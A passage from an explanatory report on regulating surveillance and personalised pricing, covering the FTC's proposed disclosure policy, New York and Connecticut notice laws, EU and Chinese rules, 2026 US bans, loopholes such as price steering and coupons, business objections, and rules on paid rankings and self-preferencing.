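US lawmakers have concentrated on prices. According to *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026), more than 50 bills on surveillance pricing were pending in 26 states in the summer of 2026.

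### The FTC's test of what buyers expect

The main federal proposal is the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), which the FTC released for comment on 19 August after a 2–0 vote. The FTC acknowledges that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, so it relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

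The argument about deception is that shoppers reasonably expect the price on a shelf or product page to be the one anybody else would see there at that moment, so a shop misleads them if it sets the price from personal data without saying so. The silence also affects what they do, because a buyer who knew could open a private browser window, try another shop or decide not to buy.

The FTC also argues that hiding personalised prices is unfair. By law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that buyers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. People can hardly avoid a surcharge they don't know about, and sellers could provide any benefits of personalised prices without hiding them.

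Some price differences pass this test. People know that ride fares rise when drivers are scarce, and that insurers and lenders charge according to individual risk. But the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment* (2026) that the proposal is not limited to prices set by software. It could also cover a clerk who looks up a customer's file before quoting a price.

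Where buyers expect a common price, the FTC wants sellers to disclose clearly and conspicuously:

- that the price is personalised,
- the basis for personalising it, and
- the types of data used.

Telling customers that a price was "specially selected" for them would probably be misleading. It would probably be enough to tell them that the price reflects their estimated willingness to pay, based on what they have bought from the same shop through the same account. The FTC compares this to credit reports. A lender that charges someone more because of a credit report has to tell them so, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes in the report.

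The proposal includes seven examples of undisclosed pricing that would raise concerns. For example, a food delivery company charges more to people who, according to its data, are unlikely or unable to leave home. A hotel charges more to someone travelling to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company charges more to people who have no competitor's app on their phone. These examples resemble the case in the Canadian survey of a landlord who raised the rent because the tenant was unlikely to move.

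The last example is a retailer that charges more when it can tell that an online customer is in its shop or car park. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a similar case with several Californian district attorneys. They accused it of showing lower prices to people in the car park than to people inside, according to Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. Kim describes the reverse in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (2026), where a television cost $499 in the app inside the shop and $599 in the car park. Smalley's version makes more commercial sense, since someone already in the shop is less likely to go elsewhere.

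The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner objects in *Second Sweep* (2026) that the FTC cites no evidence for what shoppers expect in a shop. Polls don't settle what they expect. Most US voters in the GBAO poll expected surveillance pricing to raise their grocery bills, but someone who expects that may still assume everyone pays the same price for the milk in front of them.

A more serious problem is that as more sellers personalise their prices, fewer people will expect equal ones, and at some point a seller's silence will no longer mislead anybody. The regulars would still be paying €2 more, but the deception argument would no longer apply. The test therefore protects buyers less as personalised pricing becomes more common.

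Disclosure may not be enough to satisfy the FTC either, because the agency has taken no position on whether a fully disclosed personalised price could still be unfair. The comment period on its proposed policy statement ended on 25 September, after an extension reported in DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026), and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version. A final statement would not be a binding rule, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation of existing law in each case. But Morgan Lewis expects courts and state authorities to use it as a guide. In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay, as Smalley reports.

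### One-sentence notices

New York State has required a notice with fixed wording since November 2025: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The National Retail Federation, a trade association, argued that the law forces shops to make statements against their will, but a federal judge dismissed its case in October 2025.

If an app personalises the fees of two neighbours, the one who pays €3 and the one who pays €5 see the same one-sentence disclosure. They learn from it that comparing fees may be worthwhile, but not who got the better deal or what information made the difference.

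From July 2027, Connecticut will require some businesses to use a more informative sentence: "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Buyers learn which way the price moved, but whether it counts as an increase depends on the baseline price. If the app declares €5 to be its standard fee and takes €2 off for occasional customers, it can argue that it has not increased anyone's price.

The FTC's three disclosures would give buyers more information than either sentence does, but they would be harder to write, as the law firm InfoLawGroup explains in *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026). A pricing system may use many kinds of data, which can vary by product and perhaps by person. The seller would have to describe them clearly at the point of sale, preferably without alarming buyers.

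EU law imposes a duty similar to New York's. Since May 2022, online sellers have had to tell consumers before a purchase if an automated system has personalised the price. They do not have to say which data the system used or whether the price went up, and the duty does not cover prices that only follow demand. In 2025 the European Commission consulted on a possible Digital Fairness Act, with personalisation among the subjects.

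### Whether a notice changes anything

A notice can protect buyers directly, by prompting them to look elsewhere, or indirectly, by making the practice too embarrassing or unprofitable to continue. A small reaction may be enough for the indirect effect. In the earlier delivery example, personalised fees earn the app an average of €1.60 per customer, compared with €1.50 from charging everyone €5, so losing a small share of customers could erase the gain.

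Now suppose the regulars see a notice, and the share of them who order falls from 80 percent to q. The app makes €3 on each of their orders and an average of €0.80 per occasional customer, so personalised fees earn it less than a single fee of €5 when

(3q + 0.80) / 2 < 1.50, or q < 0.73.

The notice therefore has to put off only about one in twelve of the regular customers who would otherwise have ordered. But the app would then charge everyone €5. Regular customers would pay as much as before, while the fee for occasional customers would rise from €3 to €5 and the share of them who order would fall from 80 to 20 percent.

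Detailed notices may provoke more anger than vague ones. Priester and colleagues (2020), whose research the FTC cites, found that people consider prices less fair when sellers set them for individuals than for broader groups. A notice that lists someone's past purchases makes it obvious how individual the price is. Such notices may help discourage personalised pricing, but the finding suggests that sellers who are honest about the practice should not expect customers to trust them more.

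All this assumes that people read the notice. Experience with advert labels is discouraging, since about half of the Amazon customers in the 2019 survey did not recognise the adverts. But a label may affect purchases even if many people miss it. Sponsored products had less appeal in Farronato and colleagues' study, perhaps because some shoppers saw the label and were wary of it.

Disclosure protects buyers by letting them refuse a price, so it is least useful to the people in the FTC's own examples, who are charged more because they cannot refuse. Someone who cannot leave home, or who needs a ride to hospital in an emergency, may read the whole notice and still have to pay.

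### The bans of 2026

Several US states and cities have therefore gone further. Lent and colleagues, Smalley and Kim describe the following laws and bills:

| Place | What the ban covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food retailers and delivery services that use personal data to charge more for food | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | All retailers and third-party delivery services; some other businesses must display a notice | In force from 1 July 2027 |
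| New Jersey | Groceries and certain household goods | In force from 1 August 2027 |
| Seattle | Similar to New York City's bill | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Goods and services sold online or in person | Passed on 12 November 2026, awaiting the mayor's signature |
| New York State | Sales online and in shops, with some exceptions | Passed in June 2026, still unsigned in mid-November |

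Maryland's is the only state ban that has taken effect, and it did so recently, so it is too early to know how these laws affect prices. The ban is also narrow. It concerns higher food prices, so it might not apply to an app that charges everyone the same for the meal but personalises the delivery fee.

New York City's bill, which the council passed by 44 votes to 5, is much broader. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), it forbids businesses to quote customers different prices for identical goods or services when an algorithm using personal data set those prices, even in part. It exempts "bona fide discounts" and certain regulated activity. The council says that genuine and transparent offers remain legal, including loyalty programmes, two-for-one deals and discounts for students and veterans. The Dutch respondents found these practices among the most acceptable.

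Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the bill but had apparently not signed it by early December. The state bill's prospects are less certain, because campaigners fear that Governor Kathy Hochul will weaken it before signing.

The city could fine a business up to $1,000 for each violation. An app that gains $2 from every surcharge would lose money on average if the city caught more than one violation in 500 and always imposed the maximum fine. That detection rate may be hard to reach, because a customer sees only one price and a regulator cannot tell from a receipt what determined it. The council relied partly on a whistleblower, who said that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Without whistleblowers, the city will need company documents or careful audits.

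Laws also differ on whether buyers can sue for themselves. New Jersey was the first state to allow it for personalised pricing. New York State's legislators removed that right from their bill, and in *New York legislature passes key bill to curb personalized pricing*, Consumer Reports asks the governor to restore it. A right to sue would give more people a reason to look for violations, but the violations would be just as hard to prove.

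China has had a national ban for longer. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid platforms from using algorithms to set unreasonably different prices based on consumers' preferences or buying habits. The ban covers the complaint about regular customers, but complaints continued, and regulators issued further rules in January 2026. Either platforms did not comply or users kept suspecting unfair pricing that they could not check. The word "unreasonably" also leaves room to dispute whether the ban covers new-customer discounts.

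### Price steering, coupons and random tests

The hardest cases for these laws are the ones in which buyers pay different amounts but nobody has plainly personalised a price.

New York City's definition of surveillance pricing requires different prices for the same product, so it does not cover price steering. The privacy campaign group EPIC describes the bill the same way in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (2026). The booking site that shows Mac users the more expensive hotel first would therefore comply, because each hotel costs the same for everybody. In *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026), Durbin mentions the new parent who sees more expensive baby thermometers first, but that example comes from the FTC's earlier study. All seven examples in the FTC proposal concern the price of an item, not its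 place in a list.

Rules about recommendations come closer to solving this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling, and China's rules let users switch off recommendations based on personal characteristics. With profiling off, Mac users and others should see the hotels in the same order. But this helps only people who find the setting. A site could also still put the more expensive hotel first for everyone, and all guests would then pay as much on average as the Mac users.

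Personal coupons are a problem for any law that exempts discounts, because a coupon for selected customers has the same effect as a personalised price. How New York City's bill would treat them depends largely on how the authorities interpret "bona fide". A coupon for anyone's first order is open and easy to check, but one sent to customers selected by a secret model is hard to call transparent, even though it only lowers the price.

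Lawyers disagree about whether the FTC's proposal covers coupons. InfoLawGroup says it does not address coupons or loyalty discounts, but Crowell & Moring includes both when it explains the required disclosures in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The proposal never mentions coupons, which favours InfoLawGroup's reading. It does say that a seller may deceive buyers who think a price is a reward for past purchases when it is a higher price based on their income. A shop that is honest about a real discount has less to fear, but the FTC should say so explicitly, because companies admit to using personal data most openly in promotions.

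Random price tests fall outside the ban for a different reason. If Instacart assigned customers to prices at random, as it says, personal data did not determine who paid more, and the city's definition would probably not apply. Yet the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing* (2026) uses Instacart's price differences to explain the problem the bill addresses. Lawyers could argue that the account number or cookie that keeps a customer in one test group is itself personal data. If that argument succeeded, the ban would cover every such test, including those that only look for a better single price.

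The FTC's proposal has the same gap. It requires disclosure only when a price is personalised, although shoppers who expect everyone to see one price are just as mistaken during a random test. A simpler rule would require the same price for everyone who buys the same item from the same shop at the same time, apart from published discounts. Instacart promised much the same when it ended its tests. That rule would cover random tests and secret coupons, but not steering, and nobody would have to prove what data a company used.

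The definition of personal data can also create a loophole. As introduced, New York City's bill referred to data "collected through surveillance technology", and EPIC asked the council to delete the phrase. A shop might have argued that its own order records, which are all it needs to charge regular customers more, are ordinary bookkeeping rather than surveillance. The sponsors presumably did not intend this exception, since the NYC Food Policy Center counts purchase history among the data the bill targets.

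### The case against bans

Business groups mainly warn that customers will lose discounts. Josh Gold, a spokesperson for Uber, told Kim that the New York City law would make it harder for small restaurants with little money for marketing to reach customers, and put them at a disadvantage against national chains. Uber Eats lets restaurants offer discounts based on what people previously searched for and ordered. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, who sponsored the bill, replied that it would not affect discounts.

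Gold's argument has some force. Suppose a noodle shop can afford 100 coupons. If it offers them to everyone, regulars may use 70 on meals they would have bought anyway, leaving only 30 to bring in new customers. If only new customers can use them, all 100 will bring in new customers. A chain can afford to waste 70 coupons more easily than a family restaurant can.

But the noodle shop can do this without a secret model. It can publish an offer of €2 off anyone's first order, which should count as a bona fide discount. It could even announce a discount for people who have searched for ramen. The shop would lose only the offers it would be unwilling to explain to customers, which are the ones people object to most. This works only if the city confirms that such offers are legal, since small restaurants can't afford to find out in court.

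A ban could also remove lower prices that sellers don't call discounts. In the delivery example, an app that must charge everyone the same fee will charge €5, because a single fee of €3 would earn it only €0.85 per customer. As with the notice, regulars gain nothing and many occasional customers stop ordering. A cap on the highest prices might harm customers less, since Dubé and Misra found that such a cap would prevent most of the loss to ZipRecruiter's customers. A law that limited how much more one customer could pay than another might preserve many of the lower prices, but none of the US bans described here sets such a limit.

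Opponents also object that the laws are too broad. The Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on Int. 891* (2026) strongly opposed the city's bill on behalf of large employers. Lent and colleagues, who advise businesses, write that many of the pending bills may be too broad and may miss the activities they are meant to stop. The cases of steering and random tests support the second criticism, though that is a reason to draft the laws better, not necessarily to have none. A narrower rule that covers only groceries is easier to follow but leaves out ride fares, where there is better evidence of personal discounts.

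Another drawback is that a company may face a different rule in each state. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports who campaigned for the city's bill, told Smalley that businesses that have to change their prices for New York City may decide to do so across the country. If that happens, the rule in the strictest large market will in effect apply in places whose voters never chose it, though people who want equal prices will count this as a benefit.

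Economic theory offers a reason to prefer rules that apply to all competitors. In a theoretical study cited by the FTC, Rhodes and Zhou (2024) found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market personalise prices than when all or none do. A ban that covers supermarkets but not competing delivery apps could create that situation. Maryland and Connecticut avoid it by including delivery services.

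### Rules for paid positions and self-preferencing

None of the price laws affects what a platform charges providers for a place in the list. European law deals with this separately, mostly through disclosure. When consumers search for a product, sellers and platforms must clearly disclose adverts and any payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The rule on payments matters for companies such as Just Eat, where a restaurant can pay to move up within the ordinary results. EU legislators also specified that a higher commission can count as payment if it leads to a higher position, so a platform can't avoid the label by collecting the money later as commission.

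This rule covers search results, but a delivery app shows diners a list before they search. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to label adverts outside search results and to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. This explanation is general, so a diner may learn that taste, distance and payment all count, but not whether payment put the ramen shop above the curry house tonight. In the earlier example, the app could describe its criteria accurately without revealing that bids reordered half of the lists.

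Labels address the complaint about deception if people notice them. They don't help restaurants that can't afford to bid, and may help those that can by confirming to them that positions are for sale. A diner who dislikes bidding itself, like the professor who wanted recommendations based on word of mouth, would still have reason to complain.

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes a stronger duty on a few very large platforms, called gatekeepers. They must not rank their own products or services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and their ranking conditions must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Amazon's brands fell in the ranking soon after the EU designated it as a gatekeeper, which may be an early effect of the Act, although the timing doesn't prove it.

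Enforcement has been slow. In March 2025, the European Commission told Google that, in its preliminary view, Google Search breaks this rule by favouring the company's own services, such as shopping and hotel booking. In an older case under ordinary competition law, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own shopping service above competing ones, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. A rival that lost its customers during those seven years would gain little from the ruling.

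In the US, the FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. They allege, among other things, that Amazon biases search results towards its own products and fills them with adverts that sellers have to buy to be seen. The court scheduled the trial for February 2027. Unlike the EU's gatekeeper rule, US competition law has no general ban on self-preferencing, so the FTC has to show that Amazon used such practices to maintain a monopoly.

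A duty to treat providers equally is also harder to apply than a duty to charge equal prices. Prices can be compared directly, but a regulator who wants to show that Amazon's batteries rank too high must first establish where they should rank. The two tests for self-preferencing gave opposite results for major-label songs on Spotify, and regulators who rely on visible quality alone could punish a platform whose products are better. Unlike most researchers, though, regulators can demand the sales and click data that the more reliable test requires.

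Even perfect enforcement of the gatekeeper rule would leave most of the competition for ranking places unchanged. The rule concerns how a platform treats its own products relative to everyone else's, so it does not stop an independent chain from outbidding a family restaurant or guarantee less popular items a minimum of exposure. The Digital Markets Act also doesn't cover platforms below the gatekeeper thresholds, so a smaller delivery app could open its own kitchen and put it at the top of every list without breaching it.
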